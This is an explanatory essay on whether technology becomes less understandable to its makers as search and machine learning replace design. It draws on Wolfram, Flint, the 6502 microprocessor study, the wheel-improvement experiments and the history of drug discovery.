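# Will engineered artefacts stop being legible to their designers as search replaces design?

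## What exactly is being claimed?

An engineered artefact is legible to the extent that people have an account of how it works that is simple enough to use and accurate enough to rely on. An artefact is anything people make or select for a purpose, such as a bridge, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a trained neural network. People arrive at artefacts in two broad ways. In design, they build from parts whose behaviour they can foresee and describe. In search, they generate many candidates, score each one against an objective, and keep or refine the best. Plant breeders were searching long before anyone had a theory of heredity. Computers have since made it easy to search among programs, circuits and proofs as well.

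Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has argued since 2002 that search will become the main source of new technology, and that engineers may well not understand what they find. If he is right, people will increasingly have to investigate the tools they use, as they already do with plants and weather.

### Wolfram's prediction

The prediction grew out of experiments with very small programs. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells and a rule that sets the colour of each cell in the next row, based on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible rules and a computer can run them all. Rule 30 turns a cell black when the left-hand cell above is black and the other two are white, or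 when the left-hand cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. From a single black cell, it produces a pattern that looks partly random and shows no sign of the one-line rule behind it. Wolfram identified Rule 30 as a source of random numbers in 1984.

Wolfram argued from results like this, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that engineers have considered only "a tiny and quite unrepresentative fraction" of the systems that are possible in principle. He attributed this to their practice of setting up systems simple enough that they can readily predict almost every aspect of the behaviour, which rules out things like rule 30 and much of what occurs in nature. If engineers dropped this restriction, he thought, a vast amount of new technology would almost inevitably follow.

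Wolfram argued in the same book that an artefact with a simple purpose need not be simple inside, because the purpose guarantees only that part of what the artefact does has a simple summary. He expected engineers trying to optimise their products to produce increasingly complex behaviour, even where the purpose stayed simple.

Wolfram put the case most sharply in *Imagining the Future with A New Kind of Science*, a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit in New York. Engineers, he said, construct things step by step, always making sure they can foresee what will happen. The alternative is to "mine" the space of possible programs by running enormous numbers of them and keeping the useful ones, much as people came across magnets and liquid crystals and then thought of uses for them. He said that programs found this way come with "no guarantee that we can readily understand how they work". People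 can test that a program does what they want, but its operation may be as mysterious as what they see in nature. He guessed that this source of technology would in time "come to dwarf everything produced by traditional engineering". It would also undermine a rule of thumb from the same talk, that the simpler-looking of two objects is usually the human-made one.

The wording is more careful than a quick summary suggests. "No guarantee" means that some found programs will be hard to understand, not that most will. "Dwarf" is a guess with no date or unit of measurement. A year later, in Xconomy's *Looking to the Future of A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expected mining to supply "a large portion of our technology", a much weaker claim than dwarfing everything else.

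Wolfram also meant something narrower by search than most people would now. In 2002 he held that directed or step-by-step search works only occasionally, and that natural selection usually moulds only the fairly simple aspects of an organism's behaviour. In his experience, finding what one wants meant going through all the possibilities, trillions of them if necessary, and even then success was not certain. Training a neural network is almost the reverse, since a computer starts from one network and improves it through a long series of small directed steps. If found artefacts take over by that route, Wolfram will have been right about the outcome but wrong about the method. The two methods also produce artefacts that are hard to understand in different ways. Exhaustive search over tiny programs yields things like rule 30, whose behaviour is hard to understand even though anyone can read the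 whole rule. A large neural network contains billions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. It still seems fairest to test the prediction on the broad meaning, any search at all, because the worry about understanding applies to both.

Wolfram also doubted his proposal because searching for one particular behaviour can take an unmanageable amount of computing. He attributed this to computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out the outcomes of some processes faster than by running them. He therefore recommended doing basic science first, by studying how all sorts of simple programs behave and building a library of results to pick from when a need arises, as chemists do with substances. Such a library would itself be a form of understanding, although a chemist can know what a substance does without knowing why.

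Wolfram Research's *Wolfram Science* states that an increasing number of the algorithms in the company's programming language came from mining. Under the heading "Programs We Can't Understand", the company adds that the best programs it finds are often hard to understand, so its staff need automated methods to assess them or prove them correct. The company is describing its own products, and it gives no figure for the increase.

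### Three claims in one

The prediction contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The share of technology that comes from search is growing.
2. Found artefacts are less legible than designed ones.
3. Artefacts as a whole are therefore becoming less legible.

A little arithmetic shows why the conclusion needs both premises. Let *s* be the share of artefacts that come from search, *F* the fraction of found artefacts that are legible, and *D* the same fraction for designed ones. The legible fraction of everything is then

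*L* = *sF* + (1 − *s*)*D*.

If *F* and *D* stay constant while the found share rises by Δ*s*, then *L* changes by Δ*s* × (*F* − *D*), so *L* falls only if *F* is less than *D*. In an invented example where 90% of designed artefacts and 30% of found ones are legible, raising the found share from 10% to 60% lowers *L* from 84% to 54%. *L* would not fall if found artefacts were as legible as designed ones, in which case it would be 90% at any found share, or if the found share stayed at 10%, in which case it would remain at 84% even with only 30% of found artefacts legible.

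The formula also shows how the argument can go wrong, since both *F* and *D* can change. Researchers may get better at explaining found things, which raises *F*. Designed systems may grow so large that nobody can follow them any more, which lowers *D*. Artefacts would then become less legible for a reason unrelated to search, so the decline would not be evidence for Wolfram's claim.

*L* gives a found component that sorts holiday photographs the same weight as one that decides when a car should brake, although the second should worry us more. New artefacts may also add to the old ones without replacing them. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) pointed out that nobody knew how to design a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but that training a neural network can produce one. When search does work that design never could, the legible fraction falls even though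 nobody has lost any understanding they used to have.

Found artefacts may be less legible because they solve harder problems, rather than because search produced them. Engineers tend to turn to search for hard problems, where design has failed. An image classifier may baffle people because recognising a cat is complicated, and one written by hand might baffle them just as much. Comparing a found artefact with a designed one that does the same job is therefore far more informative than comparing a neural network with a payroll program.

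### Search and design

Flint's essay has the most useful account of how search differs from design. It describes search as a loop of construction and evaluation. When engineers train a neural network, the evaluation step computes the score and its gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the network's numbers would improve the score fastest. The construction step then moves the numbers a little in that direction. No step in the loop checks whether a person could describe the result.

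Design is also a loop, but construction alternates with what Flint calls factorization. A programmer writes one long function, gets it working, notices that part of it does a single describable job, moves that part into its own named function, and from then on remembers only the description. Flint calls a good description a "helpful story", meaning one that is both simple and accurate. By simple he means convenient for a human mind, which is different from short. People find a set of linked database tables easy and the rings of abstract algebra hard, though a ring takes fewer words to define. By accurate he means that someone who treats the artefact as if it were as simple as the story won't be harmed or surprised.

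An artefact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artefact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artefacts, joined by only a limited amount of construction. Flint's cat-and-dog classifier easily qualifies as an abstraction layer because it takes in a picture and outputs a label. It is not a comprehensible artefact, because nobody could divide it into clean subsystems that each have their own story. A car qualifies as both, but a tree does not, even after centuries of work by biologists.

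If "design" means the process that produces an artefact along with a simple and accurate account of it, then designed artefacts are legible by definition. Flint narrowly avoids this circularity, since he allows that people can build too much and factorize too little, and end up with spaghetti code that no colleague can follow. The claim that found artefacts are less legible is only worth testing if "design" and "search" describe how an artefact is made and leave open how well anyone understands it afterwards.

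Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Flint that we ask whether an artefact works because of the story of how it works or because of the evaluation. One way to apply this test is to imagine that the story is false. If an engineer sizes a beam from a wrong formula, the floor sags. But a compound that a chemist picked because it killed bacteria in a dish still kills them, even if the chemist's theory of how it does so is completely mistaken. On this test, an explanation worked out afterwards, however good, does not turn a found thing into a designed one. Nor does an explanation that a computer searched for together with the artefact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, speaking to Big Think, called the general phenomenon "competence without comprehension" and credited Darwin and Turing with showing that competence comes first.

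Christiano's test rarely gives a clear answer, as he said himself. Most practical artefacts work for both reasons, because people design them, try them, and repeat the process a few times. Others work largely because they resemble earlier artefacts that worked. Designers may well also be searching in their heads without noticing, by testing candidate ideas against a mental model.

Flint tried to observe the mixture of design and search in his own work. He spent about five hours over three days writing a small script to set up cloud-computing projects, stopping every ten minutes to note what he was doing and why. It felt to him like following recipes he already knew, with very little searching. But a server kept returning an error code that by convention means "forbidden". He assumed his login was the problem and spent some time changing it. Eventually he tried the names of projects that did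 and did not exist, and found that the server returned the same code for any project that did not exist yet. The trial corrected his simple but wrong explanation of the error. Flint defends the distinction between design and search by arguing that a failed test in design usually teaches the programmer something general and changes the explanation along with the code, whereas a gradient step changes only the artefact. That seems right for his script, but less obviously right for an engineer who keeps adjusting a setting until the alarm stops.

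The mixture of search and design also shifts over time within a single field, sometimes towards design. Wolfram's historical note *Searching for technology* records that in the late 1950s researchers found some error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, by searching systematically through polynomials. Most later codes came from explicit mathematical construction.

Large systems are harder still to label. Contributors to the discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's "Inaccessible Information"*, an essay on the same theme, argued over AlphaZero. This program for chess and Go combines a trained network with a hand-designed procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. One contributor objected that if this makes AlphaZero a hybrid of design and search, then OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, must be a hybrid too, since people designed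 its learning algorithm. By that standard every trained network is a hybrid, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Classifying components instead of whole systems solves this problem. AlphaZero's look-ahead procedure is designed, while the numbers inside its network are found, because they were kept for passing a test and nobody foresaw how they would work.

### Four grades of legibility

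"Understanding" an artefact can mean at least four things:

- predicting its behaviour: saying what it will do in a case that nobody has tried;
- explaining its mechanism: saying which parts do what, and how the result comes out of them;
- modifying it safely: changing it for a new purpose and knowing beforehand what else will change;
- proving a property: showing that some statement about it holds in every permitted case.

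Predicting what an artefact will do and understanding its mechanism are separate abilities, and neither guarantees the other. Most drivers can predict what a car will do but could not explain the gearbox. The mechanism of rule 30, a cellular automaton, fits on one line, yet Wolfram holds that nobody can work out a distant row without running all the rows before it. Turing (1950) made the distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it does.

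Legibility also depends on who is trying to understand the artefact. One person may be able to understand a whole bicycle, but an airliner is legible only to a team with documents. Flint notes that American regulators approve a new aircraft partly on test flights and partly on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem. A later investigator has the artefact but no documents, like a biologist studying a tree. Flint proposes measuring how interpretable a model is to a particular person by the length of its shortest description in concepts that person already has. By this measure, an artefact can become more legible without changing, because people learn new concepts.

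Flint uses sorting to illustrate the gap between design and search. Suppose somebody needs to put lists of whole numbers in order, and a single wrong answer will kill people. They can write a program or train a neural network. Conditions for training are nearly ideal because the trainer knows exactly what a correct answer is, can generate unlimited examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. Suppose the network passes every test.

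The first example is a sorting program, about as simple as programs get. Its whole mechanism is to take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. Anyone can predict the output for a list of any length. To sort from largest to smallest, a programmer reverses one comparison and knows that nothing else will change. The proof that the program works takes a few lines. A single number is trivially in order. If the first *k* numbers are in order and the program inserts the next one after everything that is no larger and before everything larger, then the first *k* + 1 are in order, and so on to the end of the list. The program only moves numbers, so none go missing.

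For lists like those in the tests, "it returns the list in order" predicts the network's output well. But there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a billion tests would cover at most one in a hundred billion of them. The tests also have a longest list and a largest number, and nobody knows much about what the network does beyond those.

The network's arithmetic is visible, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Flint says he would look for an explanation by going through the network layer by layer, feeding in examples to see how it handles each number, writing fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and then trying to understand the whole from those fragments. He expects this to be laborious and does not promise that it would succeed.

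The network does worse on modification, because nobody knows which of its numbers to change so that it sorts from largest to smallest. An engineer can retrain it, but that produces a different network, to which the old test results don't apply. The engineer can also reverse the network's output, which works but changes only the designed part of the system.

Proof differs from the others because it does not require anyone to understand the network. For a network of fixed size and inputs in a fixed range, the statement "the output is always in order" is either true or false, and a computer could in principle settle it by checking cases in a proof that no human ever reads. An easier approach is to add a short designed program that checks whether each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and withholds any output that fails. The engineer can then prove that the combined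 system never passes on a wrong answer, though not that it always gives an answer. Whether such tests and proofs can stand in for understanding is a separate question.

Flint admits that the comparison is lopsided, since sorting already has good direct solutions and machine learning is meant for problems that have none. The example illustrates the difference between the grades, but it leaves open how large the gap is on problems where nobody can write the program. A student can follow the sorting program alone in a few minutes, and a stranger who found it without comments probably could too. The network has no written account to hand to a team, because nobody produced one while it was being trained. The people who trained it know its objective and its training data, but they know hardly more than a stranger would about how it sorts.

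## Were designed artefacts ever fully understood by the people who made them?

Measuring a decline in legibility requires a starting point, and it is easy to assume that makers once understood everything they made. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico (1668–1744) gave this idea its classic form in the phrase *verum esse ipsum factum*, roughly "the true is precisely what is made". Vico held that people truly know a thing only if they made it, because they know its causes from putting its elements together. He thought that people could know mathematics, which they invented, better than nature, which God made.

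Someone who writes a ten-line sorting program probably meets this standard. Nobody meets it for an airliner, because no one person has built the engines, pumps and flight computers and all the parts inside them. Engineers also didn't make the laws by which aluminium cracks, so by Vico's reasoning they know a wing less well than a theorem. The programmers of an operating system also fall short, because they rely on chips and tools that other people made. Size is another problem. Flint puts modern search engines at billions of lines of code. Someone reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need 95 years to read a single billion, even without stopping to understand them.

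The principle is more plausible if the maker can be a group. Vico needed that reading when he later applied the principle to history, since no one person made Rome. In that sense, the employees and suppliers of an aircraft company may together know the airliner. How well makers understood their artefacts before search was used depends largely on whether this shared knowledge counts as understanding.

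### A microprocessor studied like a brain

An early microprocessor is about as well understood as complex artefacts get. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. A small team had designed the chip over a few years, and computer science students learn how such chips work. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits, such as the one that adds the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors, or electrical switches. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the neuroscientists' methods would recover anything like this account.

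Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist has. A group called Visual6502 had stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors. The group's simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game and treated these as three behaviours of an animal.

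They began with the equivalent of brain lesions, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, and none is specialised for Donkey Kong. The test shows only which games fail to start without them. But a neuroscientist who found a brain area that an animal needed for just one behaviour might well conclude that the area was specialised for it.

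Neuroscientists also draw tuning curves, which plot how often a neuron fires against some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew from the design that none of the five they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspected that the curves reflected differences between stages of the game.

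The connectivity analyses did slightly better. An algorithm for sorting neurons into types by their connections, applied to the area around three registers, found several groups of transistors with recognisable roles, such as holding a stored value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it computes. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. However, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't already know how the chip works could not have told the correct findings from the mistakes.

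Jonas and Kording gave several reasons for the failure. Each game exercises many functions at once, so damaging a part doesn't isolate what that part does. The damage would have been more informative if the experimenters had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. The chip is also organised in levels, and the methods did not take this into account. Above all, the methods were not based on the right concepts. For example, an investigator who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

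The study tested a set of methods, and nobody gave a team of outsiders several years and a free hand to work out the chip, so it doesn't show that an undocumented microprocessor is beyond human understanding. It does show the difference between two of the grades of legibility. The traced wiring was enough for a computer to predict every voltage, but the explanation of the mechanism came from textbooks. A student of electrical engineering can make sense of the same transistors that the algorithms failed to explain, because the student has a description of the parts and has spent years learning what a register is. Legibility therefore depends on an artefact's documents and trained readers as well as on the artefact itself.

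A reader of Flint's essay on search and design made a similar point by imagining that somebody sent Isaac Newton a pile of smartphones. Newton would work out very little about them, even though people designed every one. The reader suggested that written specifications, similarity to earlier designs, and division into separate subsystems all help a modern engineer, and that Newton would have only the last of these.

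Flint agreed that designed artefacts can be hard to interpret, but replied that interpretability is a property of an artefact together with its documentation, so Newton should receive the smartphone's documentation too, including any background he needs. People today are born knowing no more about smartphones than Newton did. If any of them understands one by age thirty, thirty years of study is enough, and Newton could presumably do it in less.

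This seems a good answer to the objection, though legibility then takes a lot of study, since the documentation now includes a large part of a scientific education. It also depends on one person being able to learn everything required. One engineer may understand the phone's radio, a second its battery and a third its operating system. Each shows that one of these subjects can be learned by the age of thirty, but not that one person could learn all of them.

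### Opacity without search

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, argued in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that many technologies have outgrown the understanding of any individual. He blamed the gradual build-up of parts, the interactions between them and the need to handle exceptions, all of which occur in deliberately designed systems.

Accretion happens because engineers usually add to a working system instead of replacing it. After thirty years, some parts remain only because nobody dares to remove them, and the people who knew why those parts were added have left.

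The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could affect each other, so 20 parts make 190 pairs and 200 parts make 19,900. Good engineers prevent most of those pairs from interacting, but connecting the system to another one undoes that work.

Programs accumulate exceptions because the world is irregular. A calendar program must add a leap day every four years, except in century years, unless the year is divisible by 400. If it omits one of these rules, it will get some dates wrong. But a program with thirty independent yes-or-no special cases has 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion, so its programmers may understand each case separately and still not know what some combinations will do.

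Discussing Arbesman's book in WEKU's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, the philosopher Alva Noë concluded that, if Arbesman is right, no living person can really understand everything that human beings make. That is almost certainly true but fairly weak, since somebody could understand every smartphone and know nothing about dyes. It is harder to establish that individual systems are beyond anyone's understanding. Noë listed some of Arbesman's examples, including medical equipment that gave patients lethal doses of radiation while functioning "correctly", unstable software that disrupted financial markets, and Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. These are good evidence that people failed to foresee what their systems would do, but weaker evidence that nobody could explain the failures afterwards. A list of disasters also leaves out the systems that people understood well enough to prevent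 such failures.

Noë credits the word "Entanglement" to the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who has also bred sorting programs by simulated evolution. In his 2016 essay for the Long Now Foundation, *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, Hillis called computers the ultimate expression of logical control, and argued that people used them to build systems whose behaviour went beyond their understanding. "We have built our own jungle," he wrote, and people now bargain with their creations and coax them in the direction they want. He described large corporations and governments as a second source of the same problem. He called machines that learn and evolve the "final blow", so on his account people were already losing their understanding of what they built by ordinary design.

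Hillis offers no measurements, and his examples don't all support the same conclusion. He notes that Wikipedia is too large and changes too quickly for any contributor to read all of it. But anyone can read whichever article they need, which makes Wikipedia very different from software with a fault that nobody can trace.

### How well people know a zip

Complexity cannot be the full explanation, because people also misjudge their understanding of simple devices. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on this in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation,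 answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account before rating their understanding again.

Their ratings fell, a drop that the psychologist Adam Waytz called dramatic in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017). Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

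The size of the drop is open to question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves. Participants may therefore first rate how well they can operate a device. Regression to the mean may also contribute, since a person who happens to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a lower second one anyway. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises this as a partial explanation of why non-experts overrate themselves in general, but notes that researchers disagree about how much it explains.

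Neither objection changes the fact that the participants were poor at explaining how a zip works. They used zips but didn't make them, so we cannot learn from the experiments what the manufacturer knew. The experiments do make it risky to rely on the general feeling that older technology was easy to understand, because people who are used to operating a sewing machine may remember this as having understood it.

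### Does somebody understand each part?

The natural reply is that although no one person understands the whole airliner, a specialist understands each part, and the others can ask. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, found something similar in ordinary life, where people make up for shallow knowledge by relying on a division of cognitive labour. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, extended the point to scientists. He argued that individual scientists may understand less than people suppose, and that science succeeds because they learn to use what others understand.

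The reply works well when the parts meet at boundaries that people can describe simply and accurately. A programmer writing Donkey Kong for the 6502 needs to know what the "add" instruction does, but not how the gates carry it out. The engineer laying out those gates doesn't need to know about the game. If the game goes wrong, the two can pool their knowledge and trace the fault from one level to the next. That may be slow and costly, but it is still a kind of understanding that matters for repair.

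The reply works less well for faults that arise between the parts, because each part can have somebody who understands it without anybody understanding how the parts behave together. A hundred specialists can each be right about their own subsystem while nobody has examined most of the 4,950 pairs of subsystems. The reply also assumes that the specialists are still available. If a bank still runs payment code from the 1970s, and the programmers who wrote it have died without leaving notes, the bank's staff are in much the same position as Jonas and Kording would have been without the textbooks.

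Specialists can also overestimate how much they know. Matthew Fisher and Keil found in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, and that trying to explain them fully then exposed gaps that surprised them. More educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. This result may not fully apply to practising aircraft engineers, who get corrected when a part fails. But even if each of a hundred specialists has a 99% chance of giving an accurate account, and their errors are independent, the chance that all hundred accounts are accurate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

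The fair baseline for found artefacts is therefore a large designed system in which somebody can explain most parts but nobody can reliably predict the whole. Comparing a trained network with a perfectly understood airliner would exaggerate the loss of understanding. A found component is still harder to investigate than the bank's forgotten code. Somebody once knew what each piece of that code was for, so an investigator can reasonably look for its purpose and may find an old manual or a retired colleague. Hillis points out that engineers habitually look for the purpose of a part, but a line in an evolved program may not have a specific purpose.

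## Is technology made more and more of things found rather than built?

Wolfram's first claim is that a growing share of technology comes from search. But for most of history, people got useful things by trying whatever was at hand and copying what worked. Theories good enough to design from came late, and in some fields they made search less common for a while. The share of technology found by search has probably fallen and then risen again, at different times in different fields, so whether it has grown depends on the starting date.

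### Tools before theories

Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the tropics eat, releases cyanide unless the cook prepares it properly, which can take days of grating, soaking and heating. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described how people pass the method on for generations without knowing the reasons for some of the steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses his example to show the limits of copying. A copied method keeps working while conditions stay the same, and the cook can predict its result. But if she has to use different ingredients, she can't safely change the method without knowing which steps matter.

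An artefact can be designed rather than found even if its designer lacks a full theory of how it works. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. But Newcomen knew that steam shrinks when it condenses and that the air outside will then push a piston down, and he built his engine around that. He could foresee what the parts would do, but he couldn't have known how efficient an engine could be. A lot of old technology was designed with this kind of partial understanding, and it is hard to say how much of it should count as the product of search.

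By the twentieth century, engineers in some fields could calculate much of how a design would behave before they built it. They could work out an amplifier's behaviour on paper, for example, and then build one that behaved that way. In the late 1950s, advances in theory also allowed mathematical construction to largely replace systematic search as the way to find error-correcting codes.

### The wheel experiment

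In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. The technology was a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Students in Lille formed 14 chains of five people. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

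Only two things affect how fast the wheel covers the track. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement with the centre of mass initially high up gives it a quicker start. After their five attempts, the students judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour at the start of the chains to 145.7 at the end, out of a maximum of about 154. Test scores did not really change, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at a similar rate, and most of the theories dealt with only one of the two factors or with neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

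François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. Each question offered three answers, "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" and "No difference", and "No difference" was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students who assumed all three answers were equally common could have chosen "No difference" about a third of the time, even if they understood something about the wheel. The Lyon group built its own wheel, removed the third option, wrote longer tests of 24 questions and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. Speed again rose along the chains, and this time understanding did too.

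Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, reported a third version with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The wheels again came close to their top speed. Scores on the comparison test rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a participant's wheels. The researchers also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The grades improved over the first four people in a chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong skill, since participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare them. They also doubted that we could learn much from the experiment about how people came to make bows and arrows. Participants worked through a computer screen, and many didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

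Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, defended the wider theory in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He pointed to an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles. Those who could learn from others did better than those who worked alone, and the gap grew as the task got harder. This is good evidence for the value of copying, but it doesn't show how much the copiers understood.

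The three wheel experiments gave conflicting results on whether understanding stayed flat or rose. Even in the critics' results, understanding seems to have improved alongside the wheels, not before them. This shows that people can improve an artefact before they can explain it well. The experiments are weaker evidence about blind search, because the students in Lille favoured balanced wheels and wheels with the weight towards the upper right, which suggests that they had useful intuitions about what makes a wheel accelerate. The task also had only two factors and 20,736 possible wheels, which made it far easier than making a good bow.

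### Catalysts and drugs

Science-based industry continued to rely on search when its theories couldn't supply an answer. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia, the raw material of artificial fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. He needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and one of his best was osmium, which is extremely rare. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch and his team tested thousands of alternatives. One sample of Swedish iron ore worked much better than pure iron. Mittasch suspected that its impurities were helping, so his team added small amounts of other substances to iron and found a cheap catalyst that industry still uses in much the same form.

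BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913. Surface chemists, above all Gerhard Ertl, worked out the individual steps of the reaction only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and Ertl received the 2007 Nobel Prize for this kind of work. For more than half a century, then, people fed themselves with the help of a catalyst that nobody could fully explain. Mittasch's search for it was partly guided, though, because a lucky sample gave him an idea about impurities, which he used to choose what to try next.

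Drug discovery has better records, partly because regulators list every approval. Researchers screen for drugs in two main ways. In phenotypic screening, they give compounds to cells or animals and look for a useful effect, whatever its cause. In target-based screening, they pick a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they think matters to the disease, and test which compounds act on it.

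Drug researchers first found compounds by their observed effects, an approach called phenotypic screening. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory made 900 compounds and tried them on rabbits with syphilis, as *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* recounts, and number 606 became Salvarsan, which came into general use in 1910. In the heyday of antibiotics, researchers likewise checked whether bacteria grew. They usually worked out how a drug killed the bacteria later, often many years after its approval, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. Genomics then gave researchers many possible drug targets. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, write that target-based work largely replaced discovery by observed effect for a generation. Drug discovery therefore looks like a field in which design partly replaced search.

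The number of drugs that each method produced is less clear. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares two counts of first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way. The earlier count covered American approvals from 1999 to 2008 and found 75. Of these, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 were small molecules from target-based work, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. Most of the rest were biologics, large molecules such as antibodies.

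*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Of 113 first-in-class drugs, it attributed 78 (45 small molecules and 33 biologics) to target-based work and only eight to phenotypic screening. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the count for phenotypic screening could not have fallen from 28 to eight unless the definition had changed. The later count included only drugs found by testing large numbers of compounds with no target in mind. It put another 25 drugs in a separate "chemocentric" group because their discoverers had started from a compound whose effects they already knew. Testing variants of a known compound is still a search, but over a narrower range of compounds.

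Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs. This figure counts every such drug, not just the first of its kind, and includes drugs that chemists discovered long before anyone could test a compound against an isolated protein. It therefore reflects the existing stock of drugs more than how chemists find new ones.

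All these counts also understate search, because target-based screening is search too. The researcher still tests many compounds and keeps the ones that pass, so the compound is a found component in both cases. The difference is that a researcher who screens against a protein starts with a theory of why the drug should work and bases the test on it, although the theory may turn out to be wrong. Target-based work therefore made new drugs more legible without eliminating search, and the same could happen in other fields.

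Drugs found by search can also help people design later ones. The count for 1999 to 2008 included 164 follower drugs, which were not the first of their kind. Target-based work produced 83 of them, and phenotypic screening produced 30. It's easier to start from a target once an earlier drug has shown that acting on it helps patients.

### Half a century of the Game of Life

Few technologies have a complete history in which someone can check every part, but the Game of Life comes close. This cellular automaton, devised by the mathematician John Conway, became popular in 1970. Cells on a grid are black or white. A black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. Enthusiasts have spent more than fifty years making things out of these cells. An oscillator repeats the same cycle of shapes, a spaceship repeats while moving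 across the grid, and a gun emits a stream of spaceships, usually the small ones known as gliders.

Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* (2025), treated the Game of Life enthusiasts' records as a small-scale history of engineering. Everything in the Game of Life is a pattern of cells, so a computer can check directly which older patterns occur inside newer ones, whereas historians of real technology have to rely on indirect evidence such as patent citations.

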